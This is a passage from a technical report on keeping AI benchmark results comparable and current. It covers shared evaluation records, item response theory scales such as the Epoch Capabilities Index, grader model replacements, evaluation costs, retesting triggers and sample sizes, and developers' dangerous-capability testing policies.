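The 92% doesn't necessarily indicate a fault, because this test used a high randomness setting. If a model has a chance p of earning a mark, two independent runs agree with probability

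p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.04, the agreement expected by chance is 92%. If p varies between questions around that average, the expected agreement is higher by twice the variance of p. Chance alone could therefore explain the result.

The shared records were enough to find these differences but not always to explain them. For the empty replies, the team had to go back to HELM's original files and code to work out which company's servers had run the model.

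### Evaluation Cards and Hugging Face

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that makes these records easier to interpret by combining them with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. The website also groups different spellings of a name, which helps readers find results but could mix scores from different builds. For example, the paper gives "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as two names for one model, although "gpt-4" is a floating name and "gpt-4-0613" is a snapshot.

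The website also traces each score to a specific part of a test. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% "on MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version of that benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis.

For each result, the website shows who reported it and warns readers if important settings are missing or if other reported scores differ by more than 5%. For each benchmark, it also shows how much of a 28-field description is available. Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results:

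| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Results without a temperature, a token limit or another basic setting | 96.5% |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with scores from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of scores from several organizations that differ by more than 5% | 51.9% (94 of 181) |

The figure for missing settings slightly overstates the problem, because some reasoning models don't let testers choose the temperature. But a result can pass the check without stating the reasoning effort, which matters far more than temperature for many current models.

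The 5% threshold is the same for every test and ignores sampling noise, so some of the 94 disagreements may be due to chance. The 98.2% is a bigger concern because it means there is almost never a second score for comparison. Developers also document less than outsiders. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 16.6% of them.

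Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, launched its own system, Community Evals, in February 2026. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how it works. Each benchmark's page has a file specifying how to run the benchmark in Inspect and a leaderboard of scores from across the site. Scores are stored with each model. Anyone can propose a score, and a badge shows whether it was submitted by the model's author, submitted by the community, or independently verified.

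A converter can copy results from Every Eval Ever to models' Hugging Face pages, with a link back to the full record. Before it proposes a score, it checks whether the page already has one and flags any conflict. So far it supports only four benchmarks, two of which (MMLU-Pro and GPQA) Artificial Analysis dropped from its index in 2026. It also skips models without a Hugging Face page, which excludes many closed ones. A bigger weakness of Community Evals is that authors can hide results on their own models' pages, so a page may show no bad scores even when some have been reported.

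### Reanalyzing individual answers

People can use a total score only for the analysis it was calculated for. Suppose that in 2028 a chemist finds that 10 of the group's 200 questions are faulty. Nobody can correct Heron 2's score of 140 out of 200 from the total alone. But if the record has a mark for each question, and Heron 2 got 3 of the faulty ones right, the chemist can correct the score to 137 out of 190, or 72.1%, without rerunning the model.

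With individual marks, researchers can also compare models question by question, even if different groups tested them, as long as the questions and settings match. OpenEval, a separate repository for this purpose, has more than 225,000 questions and 8 million responses. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their own database would cost about $221,000 at the prices of a mid-range model, assuming short questions and answers. Tests with agents or long reasoning would cost far more.

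Publishing a complete file of individual answers carries the same risk of contamination as publishing the test, because the file contains the questions and usually the answer key. Owners of private tests can still publish the marks under anonymous question numbers, which lets readers compare models but not check the grading.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Even perfect records don't make scores from different tests comparable. If one model gets 73% on an old test and another gets 62% on a newer one, either could be better. Item response theory solves this by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. For a model with ability C on a test with difficulty D:

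expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly the score rises as ability increases. Solving the equation for ability gives

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

where p is the score. Suppose that both tests have a slope of 1 and that the old test's difficulty is set at 0. Model A has taken both tests, but model B has taken only the new one.

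| Result | Score | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old test | 73% | 1.0 | A's ability is 1 |
| Model A, new test | 27% | −1.0 | the new test's difficulty is 2 |
| Model B, new test | 62% | 0.5 | B's ability is 2.5 |

Model B should therefore score 1 / (1 + e^(−2.5)), or about 92%, on the old test, which it never took. This estimate is possible because model A took both tests and so links them.

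The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. A published scale therefore needs fixed reference points.

The same formula works for single questions, with D as the difficulty of a question and p as the chance of answering it correctly. Batzner and colleagues applied it to answers from the database and found that question difficulty varied more in Wordle Arena, a word game, than in GPQA. When all the questions are about equally hard, models tend to go quickly from failing most of them to solving most of them. GPQA could therefore saturate quickly, while Wordle Arena should keep some hard questions for longer.

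### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The ECI applies the formula to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ECI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once from a large table of scores with many gaps. It uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

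Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show what the slope does:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty much better than WeirdML does, but it covers a narrower range of capability. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

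The fit is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single number. Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Epoch AI changes scores of exactly 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%, because the formula would otherwise give a perfect model infinite ability. It also includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting the benchmarks to a common range. A new model that scores close to 100% on every benchmark therefore can't get an ECI score until people write enough harder ones.

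MathArena uses a similar method to estimate missing results. The estimates make its averages easier to compare, but only a real test can show something unexpected, such as an older model being unusually good at formal proofs.

### Where a shared scale goes wrong

The prediction for model B in the worked example relies on a single shared model, model A. If each test has 200 questions, the combined sampling noise in the three scores means the prediction could be anywhere from about 88% to 95%. The example also assumes that the new test has a slope of 1, which one shared model can't establish. The same scores would give a prediction of 98% with a slope of 0.5 and 85% with a slope of 2. Scores from a second shared model with a different ability would determine the slope, apart from noise.

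Testers can't always add shared models later. If the developer retires model A before the new test comes out, the link between the two tests has to go through other models with scores on both. Coverage is also uneven. In the comments on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI says it tends to prioritize the most capable models, so it has fewer results for small ones.

A single scale also assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models on translation and on spotting grammatical errors in 30 languages (29 for translation). The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.56. The GPT-5 family was among the best at translation but weak at grammar, while Mistral's models were the reverse. A scale built mainly from translation tests would have predicted the grammar scores badly. The grammar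 test consists of sentences that had fooled a particular group of models, which lowers the scores of those models and similar ones, so the correlation might be higher on ordinary sentences.

Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialized model can get a low ECI score despite being very good in its own field, and its *Overview* points to separate scales for software engineering and mathematics. The forum post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model instead of one, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for models. This is more realistic, but it requires more scores per model, and many models have only a few.

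Changes in elicitation are harder to notice. Suppose model A would have scored 50% on the new test, but a short token limit cut its score to 27%. The new test's difficulty should then be 1 instead of 2, model B's ability should be 1.5 instead of 2.5, and its expected score on the old test should be 82% instead of 92%. The mistake in testing model A has inflated model B's expected score, and it would do the same for every other model linked to the old test only through model A.

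Anyone building a scale could leave out such results if the records listed the settings, but most records don't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, likewise lists better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons as future work.

### When the grader gets an upgrade

When a provider retires a model that a test uses as its grader, the simplest replacement is the next version from the same family, given the same instructions.

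Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested whether this is safe. Their graders had to rate how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3, and human ratings served as the answer key. They kept the instructions fixed and tried 23 models from six product lines. In the simple version, the model gives a rating directly. In the rubric version, it first rates how well the passage answers a set of more specific questions. These are the shares of ratings that exactly matched the human ones on the 2019 data:

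| Upgrade | Simple instructions | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% → 35.9% | 14.1% → 31.1% |

Newer models sometimes graded better and sometimes much worse, and the same upgrade could help with one set of instructions and hurt with the other. GPT-5 mini is more capable than GPT-4o mini overall, so its worse grading probably reflects a poor fit with the old instructions.

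Yu and colleagues also counted regressions, meaning ratings that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. With the simple instructions, the regression rate was 28.0% for the upgrade to GPT-5 mini and 2.3% for the upgrade to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The paper incorrectly describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct ratings. The older model was correct about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of those ratings would lower accuracy by at most 16 points, but accuracy fell by about 21. The figure makes sense as a share of all ratings, which means that GPT-5 mini got wrong nearly half of the ratings that its predecessor got right.

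The smaller rate, 2.3%, is harder to interpret. Some of it may be ordinary variation, since individual ratings could have flipped in both directions even though repeated runs of the Gemini models gave almost the same overall accuracy. Some regressions may also be cases where the human rating was debatable. In the M-GATE study, three professional linguists who rated the same translations on a five-point scale gave identical scores only about half the time.

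To explain the regressions, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash graders. With the simple instructions, the most common problem (31% of regressions) was giving too much weight to one keyword or detail. With the rubric, a third of the regressions came from rating slightly relevant passages as irrelevant. In another 18%, the model reasoned correctly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. Gemini was partly judging itself, but a manual check of 50 cases supported its explanations.

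### What a new grader does to a leaderboard

Using a different grader can change every score on a leaderboard while barely changing the ranking. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, had two panels of three graders each mark the same 17,950 responses from 25 models. The alternative panel's scores were 0.045 lower on average, but no model moved more than two places. The researchers also wanted to try another panel that had matched human ratings more closely, but couldn't because four of the candidate graders were no longer available.

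Rankings aren't always this stable. *GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several mental skills, found that replacing its single grader changed the models' ranking. It corrects for this by adding a term for each grader's leniency to the item response formula. Suppose a lenient grader adds 0.5 to C − D for every model. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty would then score 62% instead of 50%, and subtracting the 0.5 would correct its estimated ability. With this adjustment, any one of five graders could place a model on the shared scale with an average error of about 0.13, or roughly 3 percentage points for a model scoring near 50%.

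This correction works only if a grader is about equally lenient toward all models and questions. A new grader that relies too heavily on keywords would score some answers too low and others too high, and a single number can't correct both errors.

M-GATE deals with the problem through version numbers. Each model translates 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then rate how much of the meaning survived, on a scale of 1 to 5. When one of the three is retired, Burkert and colleagues plan to follow these rules:

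1. The replacement comes from the same company and has to agree well enough with the remaining graders and with human ratings on a fixed set of 300 examples.
2. The new panel rates the saved translations again. If that is too much work, it rates a sample, which Burkert and colleagues use to measure and correct the difference between the panels.
3. The new scores get a new panel version, and the old scores stay frozen under the old one.
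4. A leaderboard version never mixes scores from different panels.

Models stay on the leaderboard permanently. A model withdrawn by its provider keeps its last score, labeled with the panel version. Anyone comparing a retired model with a new one therefore has to check that both scores come from the same panel version.

Those scores don't have to be frozen, because a new panel could also rate a retired model's saved translations. That would take 8,700 ratings per model configuration (100 sentences × 29 languages × 3 graders), or more than 700,000 for the 82 configurations in the study. The graders are cheap, but each new panel would add that cost again.

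Estimating the correction from a sample takes less work but may be less accurate. The current panel's ratings are on average 0.29 points below human ratings for the most widely supported languages, 0.35 below for the middle group and equal to them for the least supported. If the difference between a new panel and the old one also varied by language, a single correction would be too large for some languages and too small for others.

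Scores can also depend on which other models are in the comparison. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) measures how original a model's web designs are by comparing them with other models' designs for the same request. If every new model joined that comparison, old scores would change with each release. The researchers therefore froze the original group of 15 models and compared 18 later ones with that group only. This keeps the old scores fixed, but the comparison group will become outdated. If several new models adopted the same new style, each would still look original, because the benchmark doesn't compare them with one another.

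## Deciding when to test again and how much to rerun

Shared records make old scores easier to compare, but running new tests costs money. Most evaluators can't afford to run every test on each new version of a model, so they have to decide which changes justify a new test and how many tasks they need to detect a difference.

### What a full run costs

The chemistry test costs almost nothing to repeat. If Heron 2 writes 1,000 tokens per answer and the developer charges $10 per million tokens, all 200 answers cost $2.

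Agent tasks cost far more, because the model takes many turns and the toolkit usually resends the whole conversation each time. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, list what it cost to run three models once through five tests with the same scaffold, as of June 2026:

| Model | SWE-bench Multimodal (517 tasks) | GAIA (165 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | SWT-bench (500 tasks) | Commit0 (54 tasks) | All five tests |
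|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 | $2,270 | $1,305 | $715 | $735 | $674 | $5,699 |
| GPT-5.5 | $1,453 | $122 | $760 | $460 | $300 | $3,095 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $641 | $297 | $935 | $810 | $64 | $2,747 |

These costs are hard to predict. Claude 5 cost slightly less than GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but more than ten times as much on GAIA.

The newest models can cost more still. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task for the nine tests in the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis weights this average by each test's share of the index, so multiplying it by the number of tasks doesn't give the total cost, but the token counts and list prices give a minimum. The model wrote 275 million tokens, which cost $11,000 at $40 per million. It also read 28.3 billion tokens, which would cost about $226,000 at full price, or $4,500 if all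 of them qualified for the 98% discount on cached text. A full run at this one effort setting therefore costs at least about $15,500.

A full run of an older version of Artificial Analysis's index cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Fable 5.2 is cheaper per token than Fable 5, so its higher run cost comes from using more tokens. Longer tests probably explain much of the increase. In October, Artificial Analysis gave 30% of the index's weight to two new tests, one of coding and one of scientific research in a command-line environment.

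Some agent tests are inexpensive. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of 40 construction-finance tasks, estimates that running the whole set five times would cost $35 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 on Claude Opus 4.8. These estimates use token counts from a different model and leave out any extra reasoning. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, reports costs of $3,272 for Claude Fable 5 and $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. These figures are also rough, because it applies a single price per model to all the tokens it counts, but that is unlikely to explain a 74-fold difference. An evaluator could easily afford to rerun EarthVerse on every cheap model, but on very few expensive ones.

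High costs also discourage repeat runs. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests how well models operate a computer, ran each model once. It follows an earlier test in which a run could cost thousands of dollars per model.

### What can trigger a new test

An evaluator who can't test everything needs a rule for when to test again. Each of these triggers misses something:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
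|---|---|---|
| A fixed date, such as every six months | the combined effect of many small changes | anything that happens between dates |
| A new snapshot | changes that the developer announces | changes behind a floating name, and better ways to use an old model |
| New tools or a new scaffold | gains that need no new model | scaffolds that outsiders build without telling the evaluator |
| A jump on a cheap screening test | large, general improvements | gains in skills that the screening test doesn't cover |
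| Someone is about to rely on a claim | outdated evidence behind a decision | claims that people already rely on |

Version numbers are a poor guide to which snapshots need a full test. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.2 Sol scores only 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. The scores of older models can change too. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that its comparison scores come from recent snapshots of earlier models and may differ slightly from the ones it published before.

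Retesting only when a new snapshot is released also misses changes in how people use a model. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58 at its lowest effort setting and 66 at its highest, where it wrote 11 times as many tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Someone who had tested only the lowest setting would need to test again if users switched to the highest, even though the model was the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also found drastic differences in accuracy and cost between scaffolds.

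Screening tests can miss uneven progress. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the new model tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the general index. On an index for coding agents, it scored 2 points higher and used a third of the tokens. The score gain is small, but the lower token use could make a big difference to an agent with a fixed token limit. An evaluator who screened with the general index would have seen no reason to test further.

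Retesting on a schedule also helps because a test result can become less useful even if the model doesn't change. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, sorted test questions by date and checked how well a model's score on older questions predicted its score on later ones. On LiveCodeBench, the prediction error more than doubled when the older questions were 12 months old instead of one month. Scores can go either way, as two GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer material in a test of scientific citations but better in a test about the news. Rerunning only the old questions wouldn't reveal this, so a scheduled retest needs some recent ones.

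Changing the questions too often makes scores harder to compare, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) deliberately kept its index unchanged during several major model launches, then made an interim update in September because models were improving quickly.

The last trigger in the table usually gives the best value for money. A university that plans to ban chatbots from literature searches can first check whether current models still invent references, without checking every other claim about chatbots. But this trigger only covers new decisions. If the university adopted the ban in 2023, nobody may think to recheck the evidence, so the ban needs a review date.

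### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose Heron 2 scores 80% on a large chemistry test and the group wants to know whether a new version is 3 points better. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point gain. The number of questions each model has to answer is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / g²

where g is the gain (0.03) and V is the variance of the difference on one question. If the models answer different questions, their variances add up. With both near 80%, V is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32:

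n = 7.84 × 0.32 / 0.0009 ≈ 2,800

If both models answer the same questions, only the ones where they disagree affect the comparison. Abbas and colleagues recommend this paired method because it removes the variation between easy and hard questions. Suppose that only the new version is right on 6.5% of the questions and only the old one on 3.5%. They disagree on 10%, the gain is still 3 points, and V is 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991:

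n = 7.84 × 0.0991 / 0.0009 ≈ 860

The paired test needs less than a third as many questions. The saving depends on how often the models disagree:

| Share of questions on which the models disagree | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 20% | 1,730 |

Even 10% may be optimistic. In the replication example, the variance from Heron 2 answering the same question differently from run to run was 0.06, so two runs would disagree on 2 × 0.06 = 12% of the questions. Averaging several runs reduces this variance, but each extra run costs as much as the first.

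Agent tasks are expensive, and benchmarks often have too few of them. At Claude 5's average cost on GAIA, about $7.90 per task, 860 tasks would cost $6,800 and 2,800 would cost $22,000. The version of GAIA in the cost table has only 165 tasks. If two models disagree on 10% of them, a paired comparison on all 165 could reliably detect a gain of about 7 points. Commit0 has 54 tasks, too few to reliably detect even a 10-point gain, the largest possible at that rate of disagreement. Finding "no significant improvement" on such a small test is therefore very weak evidence that a small update didn't help.

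A screening test can be much smaller if it uses a looser rule. Suppose the group tries each new version on 50 questions, the true gain is 8 points, and the old and new versions disagree on 10% of questions. The usual standard for significance would require the new version to get at least five more questions right, which would happen only about 40% of the time. If the group instead runs the full test whenever the new version gets at least two more right, it will catch the gain almost 90% of the time. It will also run the full test on about a quarter of the versions that haven't improved, which is worthwhile if missing an improvement would be worse than an unnecessary full run.

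### Running fewer tasks or stopping early

Evaluators can also cut costs by running only a representative set of tasks. One method groups tasks that past models tended to solve or fail together, then runs one task from each group. If a 500-task test has 50 such groups, the evaluator runs 50 tasks and weights each result by the size of its group. With 50 tasks chosen at random, the standard error at a score of 70% would be 6.5 percentage points. A representative set can reduce that error, but only if the same tasks are hard for the new model as for the old ones.

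Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the answers so far. If the model gets a question right, the next one is harder. Under the item response formula that Epoch AI uses for its index, the information from one question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of getting it right. That product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so 50 questions at the 50% level give as much information as about 260 at the 95% level. But the difficulty ratings come from older models. If a new kind of model finds supposedly hard questions easy, the test's estimate of its ability can be wrong.

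Shi and colleagues point out that neither method makes an individual task cheaper. Their own method, EarlyEval, stops an agent once the outcome looks clear. In one run they describe, the agent took 45 steps to fix a bug but made its only change to the program at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing. An agent that keeps trying the same edit and getting the same error is also fairly easy to judge early.

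EarlyEval learns such patterns from other agents' runs on the same test. One predictor estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. When either estimate is high enough, EarlyEval ends the run and records the prediction as the result.

On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and was right about 95% of the time. It saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. An agent's score changed by 1.1 points on average, and the ranking of the 16 agents barely changed. On two other tests, EarlyEval saved 13% to 25% of the steps and changed scores by up to about two points on average.

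These errors are small enough for a leaderboard with wide gaps between scores, but too large for an evaluator looking for a 3-point gain. They may also be larger for new models. Shi and colleagues tested their predictors on each agent after training them on all the others, so the training data could include agents that came out later. A stricter check would train only on agents older than the one being predicted.

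Early stopping is also risky in a test for dangerous abilities. The evaluator needs to see whether an agent that seems stuck can still find an unusual way to break into a system, but a confident prediction of failure would end the run before the agent could do so.

### Predicting a score instead of measuring it

An evaluator can predict a test's result from other scores instead of running it. For instance, a model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI. But if a model improved only at hacking, this method would underestimate its score on a hacking test.

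Transcripts contain more information than scores. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, estimates of new models' cybersecurity ability from transcripts were typically off by about 0.45 units on the ability scale. The transcripts have to be complete, since removing the models' tool calls roughly doubled that error. The method has worked consistently in cybersecurity and coding, but the researchers could check those subjects only from late 2025 onward. That period doesn't include a change as large as the arrival of reasoning models, whose mathematical ability the method badly underestimated.

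Forecasting works better for a model that stays the same. Thomas and colleagues found that predicting a model's score from the previous year's score, rather than from the average of all earlier years, reduced the average error by about a third. Such forecasts can help a company choose between models it already has, but not decide whether an untested model is safe.

Predictions are perhaps most useful for deciding what to measure. Suppose the formula predicts 60% on a test of 500 tasks, and the new model solves 27 of the first 30 tasks, chosen at random. If the true rate were 60%, a result this high would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so the evaluator has good reason to run the other 470.

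### Dangerous capabilities

An outdated result on a chemistry test may lead someone to buy the wrong product. The consequences can be worse when a test measures a dangerous capability, because an outdated result can lead a company to release a model without the safeguards it needs.

Comparing each version of a model only with the one before can miss a large gain made through small updates. Suppose Heron 2 solves 20% of 200 hacking tasks and its developer requires extra safeguards at 40%. The developer releases five updates that each add 4 points. If each update changes the result on 10% of the tasks, a paired test would miss a 4-point gain more than half the time. The developer could therefore find no significant change in several of the five tests, even though the model has reached 40%.

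Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one avoids this, because the gap is already 8 points after two updates. To make the comparison, the evaluator has to save that version's answers or keep the model available.

Tests of hacking ability show how quickly a full assessment can go out of date. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, says its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered those tests "totally saturated" and "useless". Slater has some interest in that conclusion because Armadin works in this market, but his account fits the wider pattern of saturation. By July 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were easily solving the older hacking puzzles.

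A saturated test of dangerous capabilities can still justify stronger safeguards, because a model that solves every task clearly has the abilities the test covers. But the test can't show how much further those abilities go, or whether the next model is more dangerous. A low score from an older model or a weak scaffold is worse than a saturated result, because it looks like evidence of safety.

US federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models. Because the process is secret, outsiders can't check whether its tests have become too easy.

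### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for assessing dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's have changed a lot:

| Policy | What triggers an assessment | Interval | Smaller changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | a fourfold increase in effective compute | six months of accumulated improvements | no further testing below both limits |
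| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | a "significantly more capable" public model, or an internal one with significantly higher risks | a Risk Report every three to six months | wait for the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | each "covered deployment" | periodic in-depth checks | automated tests that OpenAI can run often |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used a preliminary assessment, which took less work, to decide whether a model needed a full one. It set one limit on the increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better training methods. It set another limit of six months on accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no good way to estimate their effect. Both limits applied to the change since the last fully assessed model, which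 is the right comparison because small updates can add up. The officer in charge of the policy could also order a full assessment at any time.

More frequent tests aren't much use if they are too rushed to bring out what the model can do. Anthropic once finished its evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Anthropic's review also found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

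Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced those limits with Risk Reports, which cover every public model and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The timing rules set no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic decides which models qualify.

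A series of small updates could fall outside that first rule. Anthropic counts the system card released with a new model as a public analysis if it covers the relevant risks, so each release can raise the threshold for the next. The Risk Reports limit this problem because they have to cover all public models within six months, whatever their size. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* adds that these reports go further than system cards by assessing the overall level of risk. The reports must include evaluation results for each model, but the policy doesn't explicitly require new runs for a model that hasn't changed.

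The rule for internal models matters more when a company holds models back. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A rule that applies only to public releases would require nothing during such a pause, however capable the internal models became.

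OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) commits the company to measuring dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement during each covered deployment. OpenAI wants tests that it can run often, along with occasional deeper investigations to check that those tests are still reliable. The investigations are essential because a test that has stopped working will keep showing no change, even when the model's capabilities have changed.

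### Whether small updates need a full test

Developers have a reasonable case for light checks on small updates. A thorough assessment takes skilled people weeks, and most updates probably don't bring a model close to a dangerous threshold. If every update required a thorough assessment, the same teams would have less time for the models that matter most. Anthropic's late evaluations support this argument, because the delay allowed better work. Anthropic also notes that one risk analysis can cover a broad group of similar models.

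Evaluators who want more testing can point out that the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". A retesting rule based only on training compute would miss such gains. OpenAI also treats any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. If so, a better scaffold can make last year's reassuring result wrong even if the model hasn't changed.

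The two sides partly agree. Anthropic had its old six-month limit because small improvements add up, and OpenAI's plan includes deeper checks because light ones can fail. They disagree about who decides that an update is small, and on what evidence. A light check is easier to defend if the company sets the threshold in advance, compares the update with the last fully tested model and publishes how large a gain the check could have missed. A check with 200 tasks could miss a gain of 6 points, for example, and readers could then judge whether a gain of that size would matter.

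Better scaffolds are harder to deal with because outsiders can build them long after a release, and the developer wouldn't learn of them from a new snapshot or a rise in training compute. Someone has to test the old model again with the best current tools. A fixed date is the only trigger in the table that doesn't depend on anyone noticing that the tools have improved.
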